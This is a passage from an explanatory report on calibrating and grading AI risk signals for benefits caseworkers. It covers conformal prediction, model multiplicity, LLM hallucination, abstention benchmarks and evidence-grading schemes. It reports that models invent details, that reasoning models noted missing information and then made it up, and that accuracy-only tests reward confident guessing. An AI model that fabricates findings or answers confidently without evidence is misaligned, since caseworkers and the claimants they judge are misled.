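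Usually more than the base rate changes. The calibration slope is 1 when predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a thyroid cancer model on patients from elsewhere. Its AUC stayed close to 0.90, so it still ranked patients well, but its slope was 0.304 and only about 61 patients had the outcome for every 100 the model predicted. In *Development and Validation of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Recurrent Osteoporotic Fractures*, the average risk was about right among 140 new patients, but the slope was 0.464. The model in *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* was almost perfectly calibrated at its own hospital. At another hospital, its slope stayed near 1, but it put the odds of a long stay at roughly a fifth of their actual value. These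 are single tests, some of them small, but in each one a good ranking would have hidden inaccurate percentages.

If the agency has no outcomes from the new population, it can try reweighting its old cases. If young claimants become twice as common, for example, it counts each young claimant in the old data twice. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* explains that this works only if people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome in both populations, and if the old data include every kind of person in the new population. HMRC's travel data would have failed the first condition, because the same flight record meant something different in Northern Ireland.

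Recent tests on image classifiers show that recalibrating on old data gives little protection against such changes. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer classifiers tend to be underconfident on familiar pictures, whereas older ones were overconfident. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of one newer model, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. But on pictures that were severely blurred or otherwise corrupted, every recalibration method they tried left another newer model, EVA, worse calibrated than it was without recalibration. Corruption pushes models toward overconfidence. EVA's original underconfidence had partly offset this, and recalibration removed that underconfidence.

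*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports much the same for models that classify satellite images, where temperature scaling fitted on clear images left calibration error essentially unchanged on cloudy ones. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms and chest X-rays, and tested them on changes such as new scanners and new patient groups. Methods designed for changed populations were not necessarily better than simpler ones. For a single model, adding a few irrelevant pictures (photographs of textures) to the calibration data helped most. But improving calibration on changed data often worsened it on familiar data, so a team has to decide which kind of data it expects.

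Labelled cases from the new population work much better. Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, trained models to spot abnormalities in images of the gut. The AUC was 0.994 and the ECE 0.015 when training and test images were drawn at random from the same pool. When they trained on images of one resolution and tested on all the others, the AUC fell to 0.723 and the ECE rose to 0.172. Part of the fall in AUC may reflect the smaller training set of 837 images. They then fitted temperature scaling on about 1,770 labelled images from the new set, and the ECE on the rest dropped to 0.039. The fitted constant was about 3, which turns a stated 99% into roughly 82%. The AUC stayed at about 0.72, so the model's percentages were much better calibrated, but it was no better at telling normal images from abnormal ones.

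### Doubt about a single case

Calibration describes groups of cases, but a reviewer judges one case at a time. Developers have several ways to detect that a particular case is doubtful.

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained on different samples of the data or from different random starting points. The team averages the models' probabilities and checks how much they vary. Suppose five models all give one claim a 50% chance of being ineligible, but give another claim 90%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 10%. Both averages are 50%. The agreement on the first claim suggests that the inputs don't contain enough information to decide it. For the second claim, the answer depends on which data the model was trained on, so more data could help.

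This reasoning assumes that models will disagree wherever their data are thin, but models trained on the same records can share a blind spot, and a change of population can make them all wrong together. In the gut images, Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues ranked cases by the uncertainty of a five-model average. Accuracy rose from 68% on all the changed images to 85% on the most certain quarter, but even there the ensemble caught only 61% of the abnormalities. It also did barely better than one model's own confidence, with average accuracy across all levels of coverage of 0.786 against 0.779. Roschewitz and colleagues, however, found ensembles among the most effective ways to keep models calibrated when the data change, especially when developers recalibrate each model before averaging.

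A check for unfamiliar inputs tests whether the model was trained on anything like the new case. The software turns each case into a list of numbers, usually taken from inside the model, and measures the distance from the new case to its nearest neighbours in the training data. The team measures the same distances for held-out ordinary cases and might treat anything farther away than 99% of them as unfamiliar. The system can then abstain, or lower its stated confidence as the distance grows.

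The check works only if the cases the model gets wrong look different from its training data. A scan from a broken machine probably does. But the family that flew out from Belfast and drove home from Dublin left a record that looked exactly like an emigrant's, so no distance measure could have flagged it. The check can also flag harmless changes, such as a redesigned form, and it misses a changed base rate if each case still looks ordinary.

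*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a long-run rate the user chooses. Suppose the agency chooses 90% and has 99 claims with known outcomes that it kept out of training.

1. For each claim, it subtracts the probability that the model gave the correct answer from 1. A result near 0 is a good prediction and a result near 1 is a bad miss.
2. It sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as its limit. Say this is 0.75.
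3. For a new claim, it keeps every answer whose result would be 0.75 or less, which means every answer to which the model gives at least 25%.

If the model gives a new claim a 10% chance of being ineligible, the set contains only "eligible". If it gives 40%, the set contains both answers. The method works because a new claim from the same population is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 places in the sorted order, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90. The probabilities don't need to be calibrated, though a poor model produces more sets with both answers.

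Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction*, point out that a set containing both "yes" and "no" has no practical value, so their system abstains in uncertain cases instead. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, which is a bigger problem for an agency looking for something rare. With only 2% of claims ineligible, always answering "eligible" would beat the 90% target without catching any ineligible claims. The agency could set a separate limit using only ineligible claims, but to find 99 of them it would have to check about 5,000 claims at random.

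The 90% also depends on the new claims being interchangeable with the old ones. If a rule change brings in different kinds of applicants, the 100 places are no longer equally likely, and the true rate can fall well below 90% while the screen looks the same.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Developers normally train many models and use one. *Predictive multiplicity* means that other models, just as accurate overall, would have given a different answer about the same person. Lockfisch and colleagues changed only the random starting numbers in the last layer of each model. This changed the answer on 1.2% of images for one set of blood cell models, trained on about 12,000 images, and on 50% for one set of breast ultrasound models, trained on 546.

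Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, propose that a system should abstain on such people. They drew 101 random resamples of the training data, each allowing repeats, and trained a model on each. For every person in the test data, they then calculated *self-consistency*, the probability that two of the models picked at random agree. If *B* models split into *B*₀ answering no and *B*₁ answering yes:

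self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1))

The agreement score is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. The system abstains when the score is below 0.75, which for 101 models means whenever 15 or more disagree with the majority. Cooper and colleagues used 0.75 as an illustration and say the right limit depends on the task.

They repeated the experiment on ten divisions of the COMPAS data, records of whether American defendants reoffended. They also tried a variant that replaced each of the 101 models with a group of 51 voting together. For random forests, a common type of model, the results were:

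| Method | Abstained | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no abstention | 0% | 36–37% |
| 101 models | about 54% | 23–24% |
| 101 groups of 51 models | about 11% | 30–32% |

The error rate fell sharply, from about 36% to 24%, but the system achieved this by handing over the hardest half of the cases. The variant shows that the number of people counted as "arbitrary" depends heavily on the method. With logistic regression, a simpler type of model, the 101-model version abstained on only 22–23% of cases, and the error rate fell from 33% to 28–29%.

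Cooper and colleagues emphasise that abstention rates and error rates were nearly equal for white and non-white defendants. In their detailed random forest results, however, the gap in predicted reoffending widened. A single model predicted reoffending for 48% of non-white and 35% of white defendants. Among defendants on whom it did not abstain, the 101-model system predicted reoffending for 46% of non-white and 21% of white defendants.

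Multiplicity can be milder than this. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo built 78 replacement models of similar accuracy from records of about 17,500 releases. Two models picked at random gave the same answer for 91% of people. For about 30% of people, at least one of the 78 gave a different answer from the others, and most of these people had scores close to the cut-off. The result isn't directly comparable with Cooper's, because Singh and Castillo did not resample the training data and accepted only models that met extra conditions, such as never raising someone's risk score because of progress in rehabilitation.

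They suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, so that the person who would be punished gets the benefit of the doubt. On releases from 2019, this wrongly labelled 28% of non-reoffenders as likely to reoffend, compared with 43% for a typical single model, but it missed 31% of reoffenders instead of 17%. (The version of RisCanvi in use missed 84%.) Some of the benefit probably comes from correcting a skew in the training data, where about 55% of people had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test year. The rule takes less work than abstaining because no one has to take over the disputed cases, but it suits only signals that lead to something harmful. If a hospital always used the lowest estimate of cancer risk, for example, it would miss tumours.

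*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out that abstaining when models disagree does not remove errors that all the models share. Lockfisch and colleagues had ensembles answer only when every member agreed, and the ensembles still got some answers wrong on chest X-rays.

### Accurate probabilities of the wrong thing

All these methods treat the recorded label as the truth. Suppose 20% of people released from prison in each of two districts go on to commit a crime. Police arrest half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other. A perfectly calibrated model trained on arrests will give 10% in the first district and 5% in the second. Held-out data will confirm both figures, since its labels are arrests too. More data will narrow the intervals around 10% and 5%, the models in an ensemble will produce similar figures, and conformal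 prediction will reach its target rate for arrests. None of these checks will reveal that the true rate is 20% in both districts.

Singh and Castillo used a return to prison under a new sentence as their label instead of arrest, for this reason and because an arrest has not been through a court. Some people go back to prison for crimes they committed before their first term, so the label was hard to assign. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a program, had specialists in sentence enforcement correct samples of its output, and revised it until its output matched the specialists' judgments. The label is much better than arrest, but it still counts only people whom the authorities caught and convicted.

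When labels are disputed, there may be no true rate to estimate. If caseworkers split evenly on whether a couple form a single household, a well-calibrated model trained on their rulings will give 50%. That figure is the chance that the caseworker assigned to the file would rule that they do. A caseworker who sees it presented as the probability that the couple are a household may mistake disagreement among her colleagues for a fact about the claimants.

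An agency can calibrate against a random sample of cases that independent staff have investigated thoroughly. If it can't afford to, it can at least show reviewers which recorded outcome the percentage is based on. Its data can support "Payment was stopped in 25% of similar claims" but not "25% likely to be ineligible", because some of those payments may have been stopped for other reasons.

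## Handling signals that language models write

Some review tools produce sentences instead of scores. Suppose the benefits agency gives a language model a claimant's whole file, and the model writes, "The claimant appears to have moved in with a partner in March." A caseworker will find this easier to use than a score of 0.65, but the agency has no number to check against past outcomes.

A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes. These probabilities measure how likely the wording is, and the same finding can be worded in many ways, so a low probability may only reflect an unusual phrase. The word "appears" is also an unreliable guide to the strength of the evidence. The model may have used it because two letters in the case file conflict, or because case notes often contain it.

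The finding may come from the model's training rather than the file. Language models can fill a gap with facts or phrasing that such a document usually contains. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated survey of software that extracts facts from research papers, describes models that made up the number of participants in a study. It also describes models tuned on reports of randomised trials that supplied details typical of a trial when the paper they were processing wasn't about one. In a benefits file, the equivalent would be a rent figure that is normal for the area but appears nowhere in the claimant's papers.

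### Asking for a probability

The agency can tell the model to state, after each finding, the probability that the finding is right. The agency then needs a conversion table, as for any other score, because the raw figures can be far too high. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a test in which a model was right 9% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 60%. The figures still contained some information, because when a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher stated confidence about 77% of the time.

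*I-CALM* (2026) notes that earlier studies got usable calibration from stated confidence, but that calibration depends on the wording of the prompt. An agency that rewords its prompt should therefore build a new table. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. Those questions are much more clear-cut than a question about who lives with whom.

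Training a model to state better probabilities can also go wrong. In the test of reward functions, one reward cut the calibration error to 0.005, but the resulting model got nothing right and stated a confidence close to zero. A stated probability also can't reveal a mistake that the model repeats when it judges its own work. For example, a model that has confused the claimant with her sister may well report 95% confidence.

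### Repeating the question

The system can also run the same question ten times with some randomness, group the answers that mean the same thing, and measure the largest group. If six runs report a move in March and four report no move, the system can abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this check would work. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

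Repetition is much less useful for catching an error that the model makes every time. Kalai and his co-authors also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is 1, but the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. Shuffling the documents between runs makes the check stricter, but every run still uses the same file. If that file contains a letter about another person with the claimant's name, all ten runs may report the move.

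### Tracing the quotations

The agency can also require the model to support each finding with a passage copied word for word from the file. An ordinary program searches the file for the passage and discards the finding if the passage isn't there. Then a person or another model reads the passage without seeing the finding and writes down what the passage establishes. Without this last step, the tool catches invented text but not misread text. For example, a model could quote "My partner helped me move in March" accurately as evidence that a claimant lives with a partner, when the partner only drove the van and went home.

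Quotations also can't show what the model left out, such as a tenancy agreement in the claimant's name alone. Some findings have nothing to quote. For example, a finding that the file holds no payslips after June depends on whether the whole file was loaded and searched.

### Testing whether the file is enough

For this check, the agency lists the facts a caseworker would need, such as who lives at the address, since when, and whether they share costs. Before anyone asks for a finding, a person or a second model looks for each fact in the file. If a fact is missing, the system abstains and names the missing fact. The agency can test the system on old cases by removing the documents that settled them. If the system still reaches a finding, it must be relying on memory, a guess or clues in the remaining papers. The agency can also change a date in a letter, which should change the finding.

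*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which large models tended to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the supplied text was insufficient, while small models abstained or made mistakes even when it was sufficient. The models were also often right without enough text because they answered from memory, but a caseworker can't verify a finding whose source isn't in the file.

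*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes training models to recall fewer facts and rely more on the supplied text. It reports that calibration improved most where the evidence was incomplete or misleading. The method addresses reliance on memory, but the agency still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and informed people can disagree about that.

### Why models guess

Kalai and his co-authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, trace wrong guesses to two stages of training. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns the patterns in a huge amount of text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Their proof uses the fact that a model that produced only valid statements could also be used to sort valid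 statements from invalid ones. Such sorting is impossible for facts that follow no pattern and appear rarely or never in the training text. Most facts about a particular claimant are of this kind.

Later training could teach the model to decline to answer, but most tests of language models discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but its marking scheme might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained invented facts. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding another test for hallucinations (confident, plausible falsehoods) will achieve little while the main tests reward guessing.

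Their remedy is to put a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions of existing tests. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For an answer with probability *p* of being right:

average score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The average score is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer that is 80% likely to be right scores −1 on average and the model should decline. An answer that is 95% likely to be right scores +0.5 on average. When the target is stated, the same model can adjust how readily it answers from one test to the next. If the target is hidden, which model scores best depends partly on how well each model's usual willingness to answer happens to suit the penalty.

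The arithmetic is correct, but it describes an ideal test-taker, and how much test scores shape real models is an empirical question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same lack of credit in four prominent tests, but notes that new scoring rules affect training directly only where developers also train on the test. Another cause is that models learn from human ratings during training, and raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

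Some evidence fits the argument. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of one model saved at successive stages of training. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, made the model less likely to abstain when it should. Training can also have the opposite effect. The developers of the model Beam used about 3% of its reinforcement training to reward answering when it knew the answer and abstaining when it didn't. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the model learned to abstain selectively rather than on every question, though this is the developers' own account.

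In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argued again that grading models on accuracy encourages them to hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

### How often models decline when they should

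AbstentionBench is a large test of whether language models abstain when a question has no definite answer. Kirichenko and her colleagues at Meta combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 with no definite answer. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. They made other questions by deleting the facts from a maths problem and leaving only the final question. A response counted as an abstention if the model declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

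The 20 models did well on questions to which nobody knows the answer, but on one set of medical questions they almost never abstained when they should have. Size hardly mattered. Meta's Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had almost the same average result. Models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and allowing more reasoning usually raised accuracy but made abstention worse. For some of these models, the reasoning included a statement that information was missing, but they then made it up and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, yet fail to decline the unsolvable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written prompt helped,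 but they don't think it fixes the underlying weakness.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. More recent results come from AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test's prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer (*Beyond Confidence*, 2026). A model gets +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, and the result is scaled to run from −100 to 100 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), justifies the penalty for wrong answers by arguing that most tests reward guessing.

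Scores on the AA-Omniscience benchmark have risen quickly. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero and that the best scored 13. By April 2026, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy then, at 57%, but scored only 20, so about 37% of its answers were wrong. GPT-6 Astra led in September with 44. In October, a new version of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46.

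Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how it and Carbon compare:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly answered | 10% | 37% |
| Score if wrong answers cost nothing | 68 | 59 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 46 | 54 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 9 points | −130 | 17 |

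On an ordinary test, Fable 5.1 would win by nine points. A reviewer who had to act on the answers would probably prefer Carbon, because only about 7% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. (The last row assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if it knew about the heavier penalty.)

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. This figure can mislead on its own, because a program that declined every question would score 0%. In September, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The Beam developers report accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions separately because the rate can mislead in this way.

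AA-Omniscience tests how well a model recalls facts without any documents. A benefits tool should do the opposite, ignoring recalled facts and identifying what the file lacks. The rise in AA-Omniscience scores therefore doesn't establish that current models do this well. The questions with missing details in AbstentionBench are closer to this task.

### Missing evidence and negative evidence in job interviews

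*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tested several of these checks together on answers to job interview questions. Its main idea is to separate missing evidence from negative evidence, either of which could lead to a score of 1 out of 4. Suppose an interviewer asks a candidate for a support job how she would handle a customer who has been charged twice. If she never mentions checking the account, that is missing evidence, because she might still do it every day. If she says she would refund whatever the customer asks for without looking, that is negative evidence, because it suggests bad practice.

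A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote all the answers, for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. Each scenario had nine answers. Three were meant to demonstrate the skill, three to reveal poor practice and three to leave the matter open, and each set of three put the same content in different words. The final test used 24 new scenarios, which makes 216 answers. Alsayed compared four methods, each of which could recommend advancing the candidate, recommend against it, or abstain:

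1. Scores only. The model scored three criteria from 1 to 4. An average of at least 3 meant advance, 1.5 or below meant don't advance, and anything between meant abstain.
2. Evidence classes. The model labelled the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient, and fixed rules turned the labels into a recommendation.
3. Evidence classes with a quotation check. A program confirmed that each supporting quotation appeared in the answer. Advancing required verified positive evidence on all three criteria, and one piece of verified negative evidence was enough for a recommendation against.
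4. All checks. This added a stability check. Where the three wordings were labelled equivalent, all three had to get the same definite recommendation, or the system abstained on all of them.

Alsayed first ran the methods on a validation set of the same size. "Disagreement" is the share of definite recommendations that differed from a reference judgment:

| Method | Validation: coverage | Validation: disagreement | Final test: coverage | Final test: disagreement |
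|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 66.7% | 6.2% | 71.30% | 1.95% |
| Evidence classes | 91.7% | 13.1% | 92.59% | 4.50% |
| With quotation check | 88.9% | 13.5% | 90.28% | 4.10% |
| All checks | 76.9% | 9.0% | 85.19% | 3.80% |

With plain scores, the system had the lowest disagreement with the reference in both rounds, but it also abstained most, so it may have left out the hard cases. In the final test, it made 46 more recommendations with evidence classes than with scores, and six more that disagreed with the reference. The reference abstained on 22 answers for lack of evidence and decided the other 194. The system decided 200 with evidence classes, so at least six of its nine disagreements were on answers where the reference abstained. The missing-evidence label had not stopped the model from treating answers with too little information as sufficient.

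Checking quotations helped little. In the final test, 608 of 648 judgments on single criteria had a verified quotation, 34 didn't need one, and six failed the check. The check removed one disagreement. Nearly all the quotations were genuine, including those behind recommendations that differed from the reference.

In the final test, the stability check withheld 11 recommendations, ten of which had agreed with the reference. All ten came from answers where two wordings got "advance" and the third got an abstention, which led the rule to withhold all three. Withholding 11 recommendations at random would have removed about half a disagreement on average, and the check removed one. It did better in validation, where 11 of the 26 recommendations it withheld had disagreed with the reference, compared with the three or four expected by chance. A rule that accepted two matching recommendations out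 of three might have kept the ten, but Alsayed tested only the strict version.

None of these figures measures whether a recommendation was correct. The references were AI-assisted, no independent person checked them, and most came from the same family of models that wrote the answers. If those models all tend to read vague answers generously, the references and the system would agree and both be wrong. Alsayed also wrote the final scenarios after seeing the validation results, and the 216 answers came from only 24 scenarios, so they can't be counted as 216 independent tests. The study involved no real applicants and had no procedure for handling abstentions. Alsayed says that without one, the system may just pass the uncertainty on to somebody else.

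### Fact-checking with the evidence removed

Pavlíček and his co-authors used references written by people. They took 300 real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated and gave each system a packet of short passages, usually eight, for each claim. Some passages held the evidence for that claim, and the rest came from work on other claims. The system could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information", and it couldn't search for anything else.

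The simplest system was a single "judge" model that read the packet and gave a verdict. Another ran the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order, and took the majority verdict. In the most elaborate system, the Tribunal, two model roles proposed findings with quotations, and a program confirmed that the quotations were in the packet. An "auditor" model then read each quotation without being told what it was supposed to prove. The Tribunal kept a finding only if the auditor's reading matched the proposal, and abstained if it kept none.

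| System | Claims decided | Decided verdicts that were right | Right on all 300 | Claims decided with evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge (9 billion parameters) | 203 | 75% | 186 | 43 |
| Small judge, vote of five | 212 | 77% | 196 | not run |
| Larger judge (27 billion) | 146 | 81% | 156 | 21 |
| Tribunal, small model throughout | 166 | 78% | 164 | 38 |
| Tribunal, small model with larger auditor | 149 | 79% | 153 | 25 |

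The fourth column also counts "not enough information" or a Tribunal abstention as right where the fact-checkers had reached the verdict "not enough information". By that count the larger judge did much worse than the small one, mainly because it declined more often. The larger judge would do more good overall if a wrong verdict did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one did good.

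The vote of five readings got ten more claims right than the single judge, but it couldn't correct most of the judge's errors because the five readings shared them. The single judge and the vote were both wrong on 94 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 81 of them. A model from another company was not much of a safeguard either. The larger judge, from the Qwen family, and a judge from Google's Gemma family were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

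The small Tribunal abstained on 132 claims, and the single judge had been right on 63 of them. Its rules caused some of these abstentions. One claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's GDP, while three passages gave figures between 8% and 11%. The proposers and an auditor agreed that the passages refuted the claim, but a rule blocked the finding because the claim didn't specify the years. Replacing the Tribunal's abstentions with the judge's verdicts gave 195 correct verdicts, about the same as the vote and at a similar cost.

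Other abstentions came from disagreement over how much evidence is enough. One claim named two men jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. A passage described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. The small judge accepted the passage as enough, as the fact-checkers had, but the larger judge answered "not enough information". A benefits agency might want the stricter standard before it connects a named person with an offence.

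For the last column of the table, the researchers removed the real evidence and left only passages about other claims. The judges had instructions to use only the packet, but the small judge still decided 14% of the claims and the larger one 7%. Depending on the system, 63% to 81% of these verdicts matched the fact-checkers'. Some of the remaining passages may have been relevant by chance, and the models may have remembered some of the claims, so not all of these decisions were blind guesses.

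At least one "refuted" verdict was a mistake. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and both proposers said it was refuted by a passage about an unrelated news story that mentioned a prank website called React 365. The program confirmed that the quotation was genuine, the small auditor agreed with the proposers, and the Tribunal returned "refuted". The Tribunal abstained when it used the larger auditor. But that auditor also rejected more good findings when the evidence was there, and Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that their models differed in how readily they decided, not in how well they could tell sufficient evidence from insufficient.

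They tested small, compressed models with step-by-step reasoning switched off and had developed the prompts on the smallest one, so larger commercial systems may behave differently. They suggest that every passage state what it is about, and that whoever maintains the evidence repeat the test with the evidence removed as the collection grows. In the benefits agency, the first suggestion would mean putting the claimant's name and reference number on every page the model reads, so that the model has at least some way to recognize a letter about someone else.

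## Grading the evidence behind a signal

A caseworker needs both the probability that a flag is right and a grade for the evidence behind it. She can use the grade to judge how far one more check could move that probability. Some systems merge the two into a single label, such as "medium concern", so she can't tell whether the probability or the evidence grade is low.

Suppose the agency's software multiplies the probability by a quality score between 0 and 1. One claim has a 90% chance of being ineligible, but its evidence is poor and scores 0.3. Another has a 30% chance and excellent evidence, which scores 0.9. Both come out at 0.27, so they get the same label. For the first claim, the caseworker should start by looking for another record. For the second, she has little left to find, so she has to decide whether a 30% chance justifies an enquiry.

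Doctors, intelligence analysts, climate scientists and forensic laboratories have all built schemes for this problem, and an agency can borrow from each of them.

### How medicine grades a body of evidence

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rates all the studies of one outcome together, such as the effect of a drug on deaths. It has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE Handbook*, tell raters to work through these steps:

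1. Choose the question and the outcomes that matter to patients.
2. Start evidence from randomised trials at high and evidence from observational studies at low.
3. Lower the level for bias in how researchers ran the studies, unexplained differences between results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates, or signs that unfavourable results stayed unpublished. A serious fault usually costs one level and a very serious one costs two.
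4. Consider raising the level if the effect is large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely distortions would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

Indirectness is the fault most relevant to AI signals. Good trials show that antiviral drugs work against seasonal flu, but a panel assessing them for bird flu lowered that evidence from high to low because the viruses may respond differently. Evidence based on stand-in measurements also loses one or two levels, depending on how far the measurements are from what patients care about. In heart disease, for example, evidence about calcium deposits in the arteries loses one level, while evidence about calcium levels in the blood loses two because they are further removed from heart attacks.

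GRADE rates the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Strong trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy gives some lung cancer patients a few more months of life, but a panel may recommend it only weakly because the treatment is so harsh. Similarly, a high grade on a fraud flag doesn't determine what the caseworker should do about it.

Researchers disagree about the starting levels. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, object that GRADE starts all non-randomised studies at the same level, even though a careful study that follows two groups forward in time is less prone to bias than a simple before-and-after comparison. *Core GRADE 4* (2025) keeps the low start but lets raters move up when well-conducted studies find large effects. Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021) makes an exception for teams that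 use ROBINS-I, a detailed checklist for bias. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Noise Annoyance* used a related checklist and started its non-randomised studies at high. Applying the checklist should lower the ratings of biased studies, but two teams can now start the same study two levels apart.

Other complaints concern how people use GRADE. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) acknowledges that twenty years of separate papers left users with out-of-date and poorly organised guidance, which the new series is meant to replace. A reader complains in a letter to the *BMJ*, *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, that people often use the scheme to lend credibility to flawed studies. According to the handbook, GRADE still relies on judgement but makes raters write their judgements down so that others can dispute them.

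### Separate ratings for the source and the report

GRADE assumes a set of studies, whereas a caseworker usually has a few records about one person. The Admiralty code, which NATO forces use, rates single items. An analyst first gives the source a letter, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable). Then, regardless of the letter, she gives the report a number, from 1 (confirmed by independent sources) to 5 (improbable). A plausible but unconfirmed report from a usually reliable informant gets B2, and a known liar's report gets E1 if independent sources confirm it.

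An F means that the analyst has no basis for judging the source, and a 6 means the same for the report, so neither is the lowest grade on its scale. A new informant therefore gets an F, which keeps ignorance about a source separate from evidence that it is bad. *Expressing confidence*, a guide to sharing data on cyberattacks, shows how analysts can attach these ratings to each item as tags, with separate tags for likelihood and for confidence.

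The number depends partly on how well a report fits what analysts already believe, so a true but surprising report starts with a poor rating. Two reports can also seem to confirm each other when both repeat the same rumour. The code requires confirming sources to be independent, but somebody has to find out where each report came from.

For an AI signal, the bigger problem is that the code doesn't rate how directly the evidence supports the conclusion. An airline's booking record could be rated A1 because the airline is reliable and the airport confirms the flight, but still be poor evidence that a family has emigrated.

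### Likelihood apart from confidence

US intelligence agencies have to grade conclusions as well as items. Under *ICD 203*, the standards set by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, analysts must express the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence in the basis for that judgement, so they can have high confidence that something is very unlikely. They must state likelihood in fixed terms, such as "likely" for 55% to 80%. Confidence is usually high, moderate or low, and depends on factors such as the age and completeness of the information, the access and motives of the sources, and the possibility of deception.

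ODNI also wants analysts to explain what causes the uncertainty, how far the judgement depends on assumptions and, where appropriate, what new information would change the judgement. An AI system could do the same, for example by adding a line such as "An employer's reply would probably settle this".

Under the directive, analysts should not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, senior officials had found this combination confusing, and agencies set confidence levels differently. All of them put most weight on the quality of sources, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. One agency's "moderate" may therefore not match another's. The required explanation helps only people who read it as well as the label.

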